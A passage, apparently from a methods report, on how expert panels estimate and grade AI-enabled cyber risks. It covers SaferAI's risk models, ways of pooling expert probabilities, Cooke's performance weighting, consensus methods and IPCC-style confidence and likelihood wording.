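The question was also imprecise. Experts asked how strong the target's defences were, how much time the criminals had and whether the AI model could solve a puzzle once or consistently. Some felt inclined to raise their estimate with each puzzle because the puzzles came in order of difficulty. Organisers could test for this by giving some experts the puzzles in a random order.

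### Nine models of cyberattacks

SaferAI and outside researchers then applied the whole method to nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states, in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They approached 43 experts, and the nine who took part estimated only one scenario, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized businesses. This took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers used experts simulated by a language model.

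The human experts disagreed much more about amounts, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about amounts also grew as the benchmark tasks got harder. Some of the difference between the two is unavoidable, since a probability cannot exceed 1 but an amount has no upper limit. One expert gave a figure only a third of the baseline, apparently without taking the baseline into account.

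The researchers also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were further from the group's average. The correlation varied from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, and averaged 0.38. Some experts therefore barely allowed for the possibility that their colleagues were right, though the group could also have been wrong.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated annual loss was higher with the best AI models of October 2025 than without AI. It was higher still for a future model that could solve every benchmark task. No single factor explained the increase across all the scenarios, and attempts per attacker was never the most important one.

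In the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated loss fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time might mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But part of the fall seems to be an artefact, because the simulated experts often replaced the lopsided baseline ranges with narrower, more symmetrical ones. If they changed a damage range of $2–20 million to $3–7 million and kept the most likely value at $5 million, the mean would fall from $7 million to $5 million. Organisers can reduce this effect by having the same experts estimate both cases in the same format.

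The researchers advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI and that defenders do not improve, and they have not yet checked the results against real incidents.

### Many narrow questions or one broad one?

SaferAI's researchers defended their approach in a public exchange with a critic, saying that experts find narrow questions easier to think about and agree on the answers more readily. They cited older research in which people estimated a quantity better by breaking it into parts. A model in parts also helps identify which safeguards matter most.

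The critic would rather describe an AI model to experts and ask them directly how much damage it will cause. Experts can then allow for things the formula leaves out, such as profitable attacks attracting more attackers and victims improving their defences after losing money. The critic also thought easy agreement on narrow questions was a poor reason to prefer them. If experts agree on every part but not on the total, they must disagree about how the parts fit together, and the organisers' formula hides that disagreement.

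The researchers replied that experts may disagree about a broad question only because they imagine different attacks. They accepted that their models do not capture how attackers and defenders react, and that they had not tested which approach is more accurate. The pilot weakens their reply somewhat, because experts interpreted even a narrow question differently.

Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop had similar doubts. They pointed out that a set of scenarios covers only part of the risk, so the total may be a lower bound. It is a lower bound only if the estimates for the included scenarios are not too high, and a model that ignores better defences could easily make them too high. Participants also doubted that finer detail is worthwhile when data are scarce, since it can make a guess look accurate.

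Most current risk models treat the factors as independent, although an AI model that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. This is hard to correct in a detailed risk model, because n factors have n(n − 1)/2 possible correlations to estimate, which is 10 for five factors and 45 for ten.

Rare disasters can also greatly increase the total. Suppose one in a thousand successful hospital attacks causes $10 billion in damage, and the rest still average $6 million. The mean damage per successful attack rises to about $16 million, which raises the annual loss from $108 million to about $288 million. SaferAI recommends modelling such extremes separately because experts find it hard to account for them when estimating an average.

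Halstead and Righetti (2026) estimated one risk both ways in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They studied worms (malicious software that spreads by itself) that destroy or lock data. They asked what would happen if AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to complete the hardest technical step. Each wave of their survey had 17–21 respondents, a mix of cybersecurity experts and successful forecasters.

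Their risk model combined attackers' willingness and capability with the damage they could do. Under this model, AI would add roughly $1–10 billion a year to the expected damage from the first major attack. The respondents' median direct estimate of the expected damage from all such attacks rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. The dollar totals are not directly comparable because the model's figure covers only the first major attack.

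The respondents broadly agreed on the size of the risk but disagreed sharply about some of its parts, such as how willing states would be to launch an attack. This is the reverse of the critic's case, so agreement on a total can also hide disagreement about its parts. The similarity between the two methods is only modest evidence for either, since the respondents had already read an earlier version of the report.

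A panel could combine the approaches by asking each expert privately for the total, then for the parts, and discussing any large difference between the two. Asking for the total first prevents the figure calculated from the parts from anchoring it. Jackson and colleagues also recommend using several models with different assumptions. Even if the estimated losses differ widely between models, the same safeguard may help most in all of them, and a decision-maker may not need to know more than that.

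### From a distribution to a grade

To turn a distribution into a grade, the panel needs boundaries and a rule, both fixed in advance. Suppose it grades an expected annual loss of $10–100 million as medium and $100 million to $1 billion as high. The simulated values for the hospital example with AI would then fall into these grades:

| Grade | Share if errors are independent | Share if errors all go the same way |
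|---|---|---|
| Low (under $10 million) | Under 1% | 8% |
| Medium ($10–100 million) | 46% | 40% |
| High ($100 million–1 billion) | 53% | 42% |
| Very high (over $1 billion) | Under 1% | 9% |

If the panel grades by the median, $108 million, the risk is high in both cases. A more cautious panel might use the 95th percentile, the value that only 5% of the results exceed. The risk would then still be high if the errors were independent ($432 million), but very high if they all went the same way ($1.7 billion). The median is so close to the boundary with medium that an estimate 10% lower would change the grade. If the panel publishes the shares along with the grade, readers can see how close the decision was.

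The mean can differ enough from the median to change the grade. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the human experts' estimates were so lopsided that the mean loss with AI was higher than at least three quarters of the simulated values.

An expected loss does not distinguish frequent small harms from a rare disaster, so a panel that grades catastrophes should instead estimate the probability that a single event exceeds a stated level of harm. California's SB 53, for example, sets levels of more than 50 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. SaferAI's simulation would need an extra step to estimate this probability, because it varies the average damage per attack but not how much individual attacks differ from that average.

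Experts who cannot give such precise figures can use broad bands. Wisakanto and colleagues use such bands when they adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the approach used in nuclear safety, to AI. As Jackson and colleagues describe this method, assessors go through an AI system's capabilities, its knowledge, what it has the means to do and the areas of life it could affect. They trace paths to harm both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm, so they should be less likely to miss one.

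The assessors then place each risk in a matrix with ten levels, using bands of severity and likelihood that span orders of magnitude. They estimate likelihood by multiplying the probability that a capability exists, the probability that someone misuses it if it exists, and the probability that the misuse causes harm. For example, probabilities of 80%, 10% and 5% give a likelihood of 0.4%.

SaferAI's researchers warn that this approach can produce an overwhelming number of scenarios. Jackson and colleagues call it robust and defensible, but Wisakanto co-wrote their paper. Broad bands are easier to justify when knowledge is poor, but they lose detail, as any risk matrix does.

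## Combining experts' answers into one grade

Whether experts estimate a risk as a whole or in parts, the organisers have to turn several answers into one published grade. Aggregation is the rule they use to do this. They can average the answers, give more weight to experts who did well on test questions, or ask the experts to agree on one answer. The same set of answers can produce different grades depending on which method they choose.

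### Three averages

Suppose six experts put the probability of some AI-assisted attack within two years at 1%, 2%, 4%, 5%, 12% and 30%. On the panel's scale, 1% to under 5% is moderate, 5% to under 20% is high, and 20% or more is very high.

With an even number of experts, the median is the midpoint of the two middle answers, here 4.5%. The arithmetic mean is (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ)/n, which gives 9%.

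The geometric mean of odds takes a few more steps. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, o = p/(1 − p), so 30% becomes 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The organisers multiply the n odds together, take the nth root and convert the result back into a probability:

o = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), p = o/(1 + o).

For the six experts, o is about 0.055 and p is 5.2%. Averaging the logarithms of the odds gives the same result. Odds work better than plain probabilities because the answers are then consistent whether the organisers ask for the chance that the event happens or the chance that it doesn't. For example, if two experts put the chance that it happens at 1% and 99%, the geometric mean of these probabilities is about 10%. Their chances that it doesn't happen are 99% and 1%, which also have a geometric mean of about 10%, although the two results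 should add up to 100%.

Now suppose the last expert had said 15% instead of 30%:

| Rule | Original answers | Last expert at 15% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 4.5%, moderate | 4.5%, moderate |
| Geometric mean of odds | 5.2%, high | 4.5%, moderate |
| Arithmetic mean | 9%, high | 6.5%, high |

*Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments* (Hemming, Hanea and colleagues, 2020) points out that even "equal weighting" can mean an arithmetic mean, a median, a geometric mean or a harmonic mean, and that analysts rarely test whether they chose well. These rules can give different grades, so an organiser who saw the answers before choosing a rule could choose the grade. The protocol should therefore name the rule before anyone answers. Afterwards, the organisers should recompute the grade under the other rules and report any differences, for example "moderate by the median, high by the arithmetic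 and geometric means".

They should also publish the number behind the grade, since two rules can produce different numbers but the same grade. Both means of the original answers fall in "high", but one is nearly twice the other.

### Which average fits the panel

In *Every pooling rule has its world*, Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) work out which rule gives the correct probability under different assumptions about where the answers come from. The arithmetic mean is correct if the experts describe alternative situations, only one of which is real. For example, if criminals are equally likely to get a weak AI model or a strong one, and the risk is 2% with the weak model and 30% with the strong one, the overall risk is 16%.

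If the experts have independent evidence, every average is wrong, because separate pieces of evidence should reinforce each other. For two experts who started from the same probability π, the correct odds are

o = o₁ × o₂ × (1 − π)/π.

Suppose two experts each put a risk at 1%, then each noticed a different warning sign and moved to 5%. Any average of their answers is 5%, though someone who knew of both signs should put the risk at 22%. But experts on an AI panel have usually read the same evidence table, so multiplying their odds would count most of the evidence several times.

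Forecasters sometimes use a milder correction called extremizing, which multiplies the average of the log-odds by a number greater than 1. Tammet and colleagues cite studies in which it improved scores in forecasting tournaments. For a rare event, extremizing lowers the probability. A factor of 1.5 would reduce the six experts' 5.2% to 1.3%, which is a big change when nobody can check whether the factor is right for catastrophes.

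The averages also differ in how they treat very low answers. If the first expert had said 0.01% instead of 1%, the arithmetic mean would hardly move (from 9% to 8.8%), but the geometric mean of odds would fall from 5.2% to 2.5%. An answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other five experts said. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) counts this sensitivity as an advantage, because it gives weight to an expert's judgement that something is very improbable. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), answers of 0.1% and 50% combine to about 3%, whereas their arithmetic mean is 25%. But an expert who writes 0.01% may have a good reason for that figure or may just mean "very unlikely", so the organisers need to ask which.

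The arithmetic mean has the opposite weakness, because one high answer can dominate it. In the original example, the expert who said 30% accounts for more than half of the total. Extreme answers in either direction have little effect on the median, even when they come from a lone expert who knows something the others do not. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* cites studies in which the geometric mean did very well on real data, but those forecasts were about questions whose answers could later be checked. For a small panel grading a rare catastrophe, the median is probably the safest default, as long as the organisers show both means beside it.

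Experts who estimate quantities usually give ranges, and it is better to average their probability curves than the ends of their ranges. Suppose one expert's 90% range for the number of successful attacks is 0–1 and another's is 10–11. Averaging the ends gives 5–6, which both experts consider very unlikely, while averaging the curves keeps both possibilities. SaferAI's simulation in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* has the same effect as averaging the curves, because it draws on one randomly chosen expert in each run.

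Averaging the experts' curves instead of their medians can improve even a single best estimate, according to *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020). In one example, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the median of their averaged curves was close to 200. Across 49 studies, errors from averaging medians were typically 1.46 times as large as those from averaging curves.

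### How the classical model weights experts

Cooke's classical model weights experts by their answers to calibration questions, also called seed questions. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) explains the scoring in full.

For each seed question, an expert's 5%, 50% and 95% values mark out four intervals. If the expert is well calibrated, the true answers should land in these intervals 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. Call these expected shares p₁ to p₄, and the actual shares over M questions s₁ to s₄. The mismatch between them is

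D = 2M × Σ sₖ ln(sₖ/pₖ).

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. Analysts look it up in a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. With ten questions, the best possible score is 0.83, which an expert gets when one true answer falls in the lowest interval, four in each of the two middle intervals, and one in the highest. If six of the ten fall outside the expert's range, three below it and three above, the score is about 0.002.

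Experts could avoid such misses by giving enormous ranges, so the model also has an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question it is

I = Σ pₖ ln(pₖ/rₖ),

where rₖ is the share of the whole plausible range that interval k covers. The plausible range runs from the lowest value to the highest, counting all the experts' values and the true answer, with a margin of usually 10% at each end. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 5, 15 and 25 scores 1.21, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55. The organisers average this score over the seed questions.

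An expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score times their information score. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight, and the organisers choose the cutoff that gives the combined answer the best score on the seed questions. They then use the weights to average the experts' probability curves for the questions they want answered.

A course at TU Delft works through a fictional panel with five seed questions:

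| Expert | True answers outside the range | Calibration | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 of 5 | 0.00004 | 1.418 | 0.007% |
| B | 1 of 5 | 0.608 | 0.558 | 43% |
| C | 2 of 5 | 0.327 | 1.354 | 57% |

Expert A's narrow ranges never contained the true value, so A has almost no influence. Expert C missed more often than B but gets more weight because C's ranges were narrower. Hanea and Nane caution against reading much into the difference between two calibration scores that are both comfortably above 0.05. The score is better at identifying badly overconfident experts, who are common. In studies before 2006, 73% of 322 experts scored below 0.05.

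Frontier AI panels would find the model hard to apply to single events such as a hospital shutdown. It was built for quantities, and Hanea and Nane note that few people have used it for event probabilities, which need many more seed questions than the 15 or more they recommend for quantities. A panel could more easily use it to estimate, say, the number of attacks per year.

### Do the weights help?

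Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 early studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) explains that this proves little because the analysts scored both methods with the same seed questions and formula they had used to set the performance weights.

A fairer test sets the weights with some of the seed questions and scores the result on the rest. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reviews the early attempts, which left out one question at a time. Robert Clemen found that performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage across 28 studies, then no significant difference across 40.

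Cooke replies that leaving out one question at a time is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and the record shows equal numbers of heads and tails. The experts deserve equal weight, and their combined forecast is a 50% chance of heads. If the analysts leave out one tail, the first expert gets four times the second's weight. The combined chance of heads rises to 68%, and the analysts test this forecast on the missing tail. Leaving out a head instead lowers the chance to 32%, which they test on the missing head.

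Colson and Cooke instead set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi extended the test to 49 studies, and performance weights did better in 42.

The advantage came from narrower ranges. Equal weights were slightly better calibrated on the held-out questions, with an average score of 0.54 against 0.43. Cooke and his co-authors think much more informative answers justify this small loss of calibration. The loss may not be justified for catastrophic risks, because a wide range does less harm than a narrow one that leaves out the truth.

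Bolger and Rowe (2015) made the best-known case against performance weights in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*. They doubt that anyone can measure stable differences between experts well enough to base weights on them. Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) report in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* that Bolger and Rowe consider ten seed questions too few and calculate that detecting a difference of 0.1 in calibration would take 1,546 judgements. Cooke (2015) objected in a reply, also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, that Bolger and Rowe had ignored a large public record of how experts perform.

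Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi later used that record to test whether the differences between experts are just luck. They randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, which should not affect how much members vary if all are equally good. Members of the real panels varied far more than members of the shuffled ones. This is strong evidence that some people are better at questions whose answers can be checked, but it does not establish that the same people are better at judging unprecedented disasters.

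Cooke invented the model and has co-written most of the favourable tests. Other researchers' results are less favourable. *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements*, by Hanea, Burgman and colleagues, found a small but statistically insignificant improvement in a forecasting tournament about world events. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues found that the weights can improve answers about the Great Barrier Reef but are not guaranteed to. A panel that has time for enough seed questions might as well calculate and publish its result both with and without performance weights.

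### Negotiated consensus

In a negotiated consensus, the experts discuss their answers until they agree on one, as in SHELF. Experts can often tell when a colleague has misread the question, a mistake that averaging their answers would not reveal. They can also check that the agreed answer makes sense, whereas a formula can produce one that none of them would defend.

Williams and colleagues compared equal weights, the classical model and SHELF during preparations for a trial of a diagnostic test for motor neurone disease. All three did better than the individual experts on questions with known answers, and SHELF did best. The comparison used only one panel, and SHELF's discussion gave the experts another chance to think about the same questions.

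The tournament data also support discussion. Hanea and colleagues found that most participants became more accurate after discussing a question, and that those who commented and shared sources more often tended to be more accurate. No comparison group answered twice without discussion, so some of the improvement may have come from answering a second time. Participants also became more confident after the discussion, but confidence was not clearly related to accuracy.

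Outsiders cannot recompute a grade reached by consensus, or tell whether the last dissenter was persuaded or gave in out of tiredness. Agreement is also a poor guide to whether a panel is right. In *Wisdom or Madness*, Cooke (2025) used data from 40 panels with 698 experts and found that experts who agreed more with their colleagues tended to do better in panels whose members were mostly well calibrated, but worse in poorly calibrated panels.

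In IDEA, experts discuss the question but don't have to agree, because each gives a final estimate in private afterwards. That seems the better choice for frontier AI, where experts disagree about basic assumptions and readers need to know that they do. A panel that prefers to negotiate its grade can still publish the final private answers next to it. If five experts privately answered "moderate" but the panel agreed on "high", readers will want to know why.

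### When the panel has two camps

Suppose three experts say 2% and three say 40%. The mean and the median are both 21%, which is graded "very high". The geometric mean of odds is about 10%, which is graded "high", although none of the six experts would give that grade. Something similar happened in SaferAI's pilot on malware, where the five final answers for the fourth puzzle average 48%, which falls in the gap between the two discussion groups' answers.

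A policymaker who thinks each camp is equally likely to be right should act on roughly the 21% figure. Six experts who all said 21% would produce the same number, but the policymaker's next step should be different when there are two camps, because a single good study of the point in dispute might move the estimate to 2% or 40%.

Ranges for quantities raise the same problem. When experts split into two camps, averaging their probability curves produces a curve with two humps, so the disagreement stays visible. *Decentralized Aggregation of LLM Predictions via Wagering Mechanisms* (2026) notes that combining the curves geometrically favours values that both camps consider possible. Williams and colleagues warn that when the camps hardly overlap, this can put most of the probability between them, on values that no expert thought likely.

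The organisers should first find out why the panel is divided. If the camps have read the question differently, the organisers can reword it and ask again. If the camps disagree about the facts, the panel can publish a split grade that shows where they differ, such as "moderate if AI models cannot connect the steps of an attack without help, very high if they can." Williams and colleagues suggest something similar for consensus panels, whose members can split into two groups that each agree on an answer.

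A panel also needs to set a rule in advance for when to split the grade, or its organisers may announce a split only when they dislike the average. The rule could be to split whenever at least a third of the experts fall on each side of an empty grade. The six experts in the first example would not meet that condition, because their answers are spread across three neighbouring grades. Their panel should publish one grade and list all six answers on a single line. Larger panels can use a chart.

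Jackson and colleagues observe that analyses of catastrophic AI risk mostly leave uncertainty and disagreement implicit in their narrative discussion or choice of scenarios.

### Voting on the grade

A panel can skip the numbers and have each expert vote for a grade. Voting is quick, and it works for harms that are hard to express as a probability or a sum of money, such as damage to democracy. In the first example, three experts would vote for moderate, two for high and one for very high. Moderate wins with the most votes, although half the panel thinks the risk is greater. If the last expert's estimate were 15% instead of 30%, that expert would vote for high and the panel would be tied three to three, so the protocol needs a way to break ties.

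Voting on grades discards most of what the experts know. Answers of 4% and 5% count as disagreement because they fall in different grades, while 5% and 19% count as agreement because they fall in the same one. With only the votes, nobody can recompute the grade using another average, check the experts' calibration later or regrade the risk if the boundaries move. In tests with panels of language models, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) found that majority voting was competitive when all the members were strong, but that both voting and equal averaging were fragile once unreliable members joined.

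Experts who are unwilling to give a single number can divide 100 points among the grades, as the MIT-led panel did with its severity levels. The organisers can then average the points for each grade. The result still depends on where the boundaries between grades lie, but each expert's points show how close they came to choosing the next grade.

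## Stating how confident the panel is

Readers can't tell from a grade, or from the list of answers behind it, how good the experts' evidence was. Ten experts who all put a risk at 4% may have relied on a dozen careful studies or on the same newspaper story. So the panel has to state its confidence separately, in words that readers won't mistake for a probability.

IPCC authors have long written statements of confidence for governments. They follow 2010 guidance by Mastrandrea and colleagues. The IPCC used this guidance for its fifth and sixth assessments, according to *Uncertainty* (2022), a history of the IPCC's wording.

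### From evidence and agreement to confidence

Under the guidance, authors rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, depending on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They rate agreement as low, medium or high. They then use both ratings to choose a confidence level of very low, low, medium, high or very high. Confidence should rise with evidence and agreement, but the guidance does not fix a level for each of the nine combinations, so two teams may choose different levels for the same combination. If the evidence is limited and agreement is low, authors should report those two ratings and give no confidence level. They should present low-confidence findings only on matters of major concern, and explain why.

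Suppose a panel considers whether, by the end of 2028, a single AI-assisted attack will shut down the clinical computers of at least 100 EU hospitals for 72 hours or longer. Mastrandrea and colleagues suggest judging causes and effects separately, so the panel splits the question into two claims:

- **AI models can break into well-defended test networks.** Several laboratories have shown this independently and nobody on the panel disputes it. The evidence is robust and agreement is high, so the panel has high confidence.
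- **Criminals with such a model could disable 100 real hospitals at once.** The panel has two simulations and some reports of smaller attacks, and its members differ on how many hospitals share the same software flaws. Evidence and agreement are both medium, so the panel has medium confidence.

The attack requires both, so the panel should have no more than medium confidence in its overall estimate. Its ten experts put the probability at 1%, 2%, 2%, 3%, 4%, 5%, 6%, 8%, 10% and 20%, with a median of 4.5%.

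Under a strict reading of the guidance, the panel could not publish that figure as the likelihood of the attack. Mastrandrea and colleagues say that authors should give the likelihood of an event only if they have high or very high confidence in it. If they know only the direction of a change or its order of magnitude, they should state their confidence and assumptions without giving a probability.

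IPCC authors do not always follow this rule. In the fifth assessment, they called it "very unlikely", with medium confidence, that doubling atmospheric carbon dioxide would eventually warm the world by more than 6°C. A panel on frontier AI should also depart from the rule, because it will seldom have high confidence in the probability of a catastrophe. If the panel gives no number, policymakers, who know less than the experts, will have to guess one.

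A panel's confidence level may be hard for others to reproduce. Miersch, Lamb and colleagues write in *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* that confidence statements often rest on expert judgement instead of a transparent, repeatable process. The criticism is more telling because Mastrandrea is a co-author. They recommend basing confidence on systematic reviews of the literature where these exist. An AI panel can partly do this by rating each finding in its evidence table, as medical reviewers do with GRADE.

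Readers can't easily guess the confidence level from the finding itself. In an experiment reported in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025), three college graduates with no expertise in climate science read IPCC statements with the confidence level removed and guessed which of four levels the IPCC had assigned. They were right 36% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They had not seen the underlying evidence, so the result does not show that experts would disagree. It does suggest that readers learn something new from the label and need the reasons for it. Future Earth's *Medium confusion* complains that without those reasons, "medium confidence" after a general statement seems to mean little more than "we think that".

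### Probability words

The IPCC has a separate scale for likelihood. US intelligence agencies have one as well, in the *Analytic Standards*. The two scales use some of the same words for different probabilities:

| IPCC term | Probability | US intelligence term | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | Almost certain | 95–99% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | Very likely | 80–95% |
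| Likely | 66–100% | Likely | 55–80% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | Almost no chance | 1–5% |

The IPCC calls a 15% chance "unlikely", while American intelligence analysts call it "very unlikely". Unlike the intelligence ranges, the IPCC's also overlap, so a 95% chance is both "likely" and "very likely". Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors against writing "about as likely as not" when they mean that they don't know.

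Neither scale suits catastrophes, because the lowest IPCC term covers both a 1-in-200 chance and a 1-in-a-million chance, and the intelligence scale has no term for chances below 1%. An analyst using the intelligence scale would describe the panel's 4.5% as "almost no chance", which is a poor description of a 1-in-22 chance of losing the computers in 100 hospitals.

Intelligence analysts usually rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, based mainly on their sources. High confidence requires good information from several sources. Moderate confidence means the information is credible but not good enough or well enough corroborated for a higher rating, and low confidence means it is fragmentary or questionable. Because these ratings depend more on sources than on agreement among experts, "high confidence" in an intelligence report does not mean quite the same as it does in an IPCC report.

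Reviewers can also bargain over defined terms. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers sentence by sentence. *Uncertainty* describes how Saudi Arabia's delegation objected to "unequivocally" in 2021 and argued that "dominant" was not one of the IPCC's defined terms. The chapter interprets the delegation's repeated demands for defined or quantified wording partly as a way to slow the meeting down. A developer or ministry reviewing a draft on AI risk could use the same tactic. Organisers can resist it more easily if they record the experts' numbers before anyone chooses the words.

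### How readers understand the words

Official definitions don't ensure that readers understand the terms as intended. In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people to read sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report and put a number on each probability term. Their answers differed significantly from the official meanings, even when they could consult the definitions.

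Budescu and other researchers later tested the terms on members of the public in 24 countries. People tended to choose numbers closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, too low for "very likely" and too high for "very unlikely". When the researchers printed the numerical range beside each term, the answers came closer to the official meanings. At an IPCC (2016) meeting on communication, Budescu recommended this format and proposed letting authors narrow the range when the evidence allows it. If "likely" normally meant 60–85%, for example, they could write "likely (65–75%)".

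Experts misread the terms too. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed people who were working on IPCC reports in 2018. The survey link attracted 346 of them, though many skipped questions. The experts gave the range of probabilities that they thought each of four phrases described:

| Phrase | Experts' ranges that fell within the official one |
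|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

The test was strict, because an expert who took "likely" to mean 60–80% failed it, although most of that range is above 66%. But the drop from high to medium confidence is large, even though the official range for a term is the same in both cases. With medium confidence, the experts' ranges were wider and closer to 50%, so they took a "very unlikely" event to be more probable, and a "likely" event less probable, than with high confidence. A panel that adds "medium confidence" to a sentence about a small chance of catastrophe may unintentionally raise readers' estimate of that chance.

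Experts in the survey also applied the guidance unevenly. Among physical scientists, 81% said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with about half of engineers and social scientists. Only 16 physical scientists answered, so the size of that gap is uncertain. The guidance requires experts not to give a level of confidence when evidence and agreement are both low, but only 12% declined to give one when the survey described such a finding. The experts also gave slightly more weight to evidence than to agreement. A panel of engineers, biologists and lawyers should therefore practise on a few examples before rating its own findings.

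Reading several reports creates another difficulty. *Combining probability forecasts* (Mislavsky and Gaertig, 2019) reports that people who see two forecasts of 60% usually average them and stay near 60%. If two forecasters say "likely", however, people tend to add up the words and conclude that the event is very likely. Someone who reads three summaries of AI risk based on the same evidence could therefore become nearly certain of something that none of their authors thought certain.

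*Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (2025) explains that "unlikely" and "the likelihood is low" make people think of reasons why an event will not happen, while "there is a small chance" emphasizes the possibility that it will. This choice of words matters when a catastrophe is improbable but worth preparing for. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that people may also interpret probability words differently depending on how serious they think the consequences are.

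These findings are a reason to put the number first and any word after it, as in "4.5%, or about 1 in 22 (a small chance)". The number should appear in the sentence itself, because Budescu, Broomell and Por found that people misread probability terms even when the definitions were available. The panel should state its confidence in a separate sentence and give a reason for it.

### What the confidence is about

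A separate sentence makes the statement easier to read but does not resolve a logical problem in the IPCC's system. The fifth assessment also found, with high confidence, that the eventual warming from doubled carbon dioxide was "likely" between 1.5 and 4.5°C. "Likely" means at least 66%, so warming above 6°C, which is outside that range, has a probability of at most about a third, also with high confidence. Yet the report gives only medium confidence to its direct statement about warming above 6°C. If confidence describes how well scientists understand an outcome, the report gives two levels of confidence for the same outcome.

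IPCC authors disagree about how the confidence and likelihood scales relate. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* (2020) examined how IPCC authors interpreted the terms and used them in three special reports. According to Kause and colleagues' summary of the research, some authors treat confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others see confidence as a judgement of the quality of a likelihood estimate.

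Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2017), in *Climate Change Assessments*, propose a solution in which confidence applies to a statement about probability, such as "the probability is at most 10%", rather than to the outcome. The IPCC can then have medium confidence that the probability of warming above 6°C is at most 10%, and high confidence that it is at most a third. These judgements are consistent because "at most a third" is a weaker claim than "at most 10%".

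The hospital panel could likewise say that the probability of the attack is 2–10% with medium confidence and 0.5–25% with high confidence. The narrower range covers all but the lowest and highest of the ten experts' answers. The wider one covers all ten and adds a margin for errors that the experts may share.

In the formal version, assessors begin with many probability distributions, each of which is one possible view of the risk. They put the most plausible in a set L₀, then add less plausible ones to form a larger set L₁, and so on. For an event A, the range at each level is

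[lowest p(A), highest p(A)], for all distributions p in Lᵢ.

Since L₁ contains everything in L₀, its range can never be narrower than L₀'s. The panel can use this to check its own statements. It cannot have high confidence in 3–8% and only medium confidence in 2–10%, because anyone who accepts the first range must accept the second.

Nested ranges also let confidence affect decisions. Bradley, Helgeson and Hill use a rule, developed by Hill, that people should demand more confidence, and so use a wider range, when more is at stake. Suppose a backup system would prevent the damage from the hospital attack and costs 15% as much as that damage. A cautious buyer assumes the highest probability in the range. With the 2–10% range, the expected damage is at most 10% of the full damage, which is less than the system costs, so the system isn't worth buying. With the 0.5–25% range, the expected damage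 could reach 25%, so the system is worth buying. Under Hill's rule, the buyer would use the first range if the attack threatened only a minor inconvenience and the second if it threatened patients' lives. Always assuming the worst case can be too cautious, and other rules average the best and worst cases.

*The IPCC Uncertainty Framework*, a critique of the proposal, argues that the IPCC could not use it. For most climate variables, scientists do not have a set of distributions that each take all the evidence into account. Even if they did, nobody would have a principled way to sort them by plausibility. The critique also rejects the idea that confidence measures the weight of evidence behind a range, because assessors base the narrow and wide ranges on the same evidence.

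In *Navigating confidence–precision trade-offs in assessment*, Bradley, Helgeson and Hill (2025) reply that their proposal does not depend on any particular procedure for setting confidence levels, and that IPCC authors used a version of the disputed procedure in the sixth assessment. They say the objection to trading precision for confidence comes from an "overzealous Bayesianism". They seem right on this last point, since the same evidence supports a wide range better than a narrow one, as with the IPCC's embers.

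A more serious problem is the lack of a principled way to sort the distributions. An AI panel at least has a starting point, because its experts have each stated a probability after reading the same evidence table. But those answers don't determine whether 0.5–25% deserves "high" or "medium" confidence. The panel has to adopt a convention, such as using the middle 80% of answers for medium confidence, and publish it. Another panel with a different convention could label identical answers differently. If the evidence is weak, the panel should widen the range or lower the label even when all the experts give nearly the same number.

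### Alternatives to a single probability

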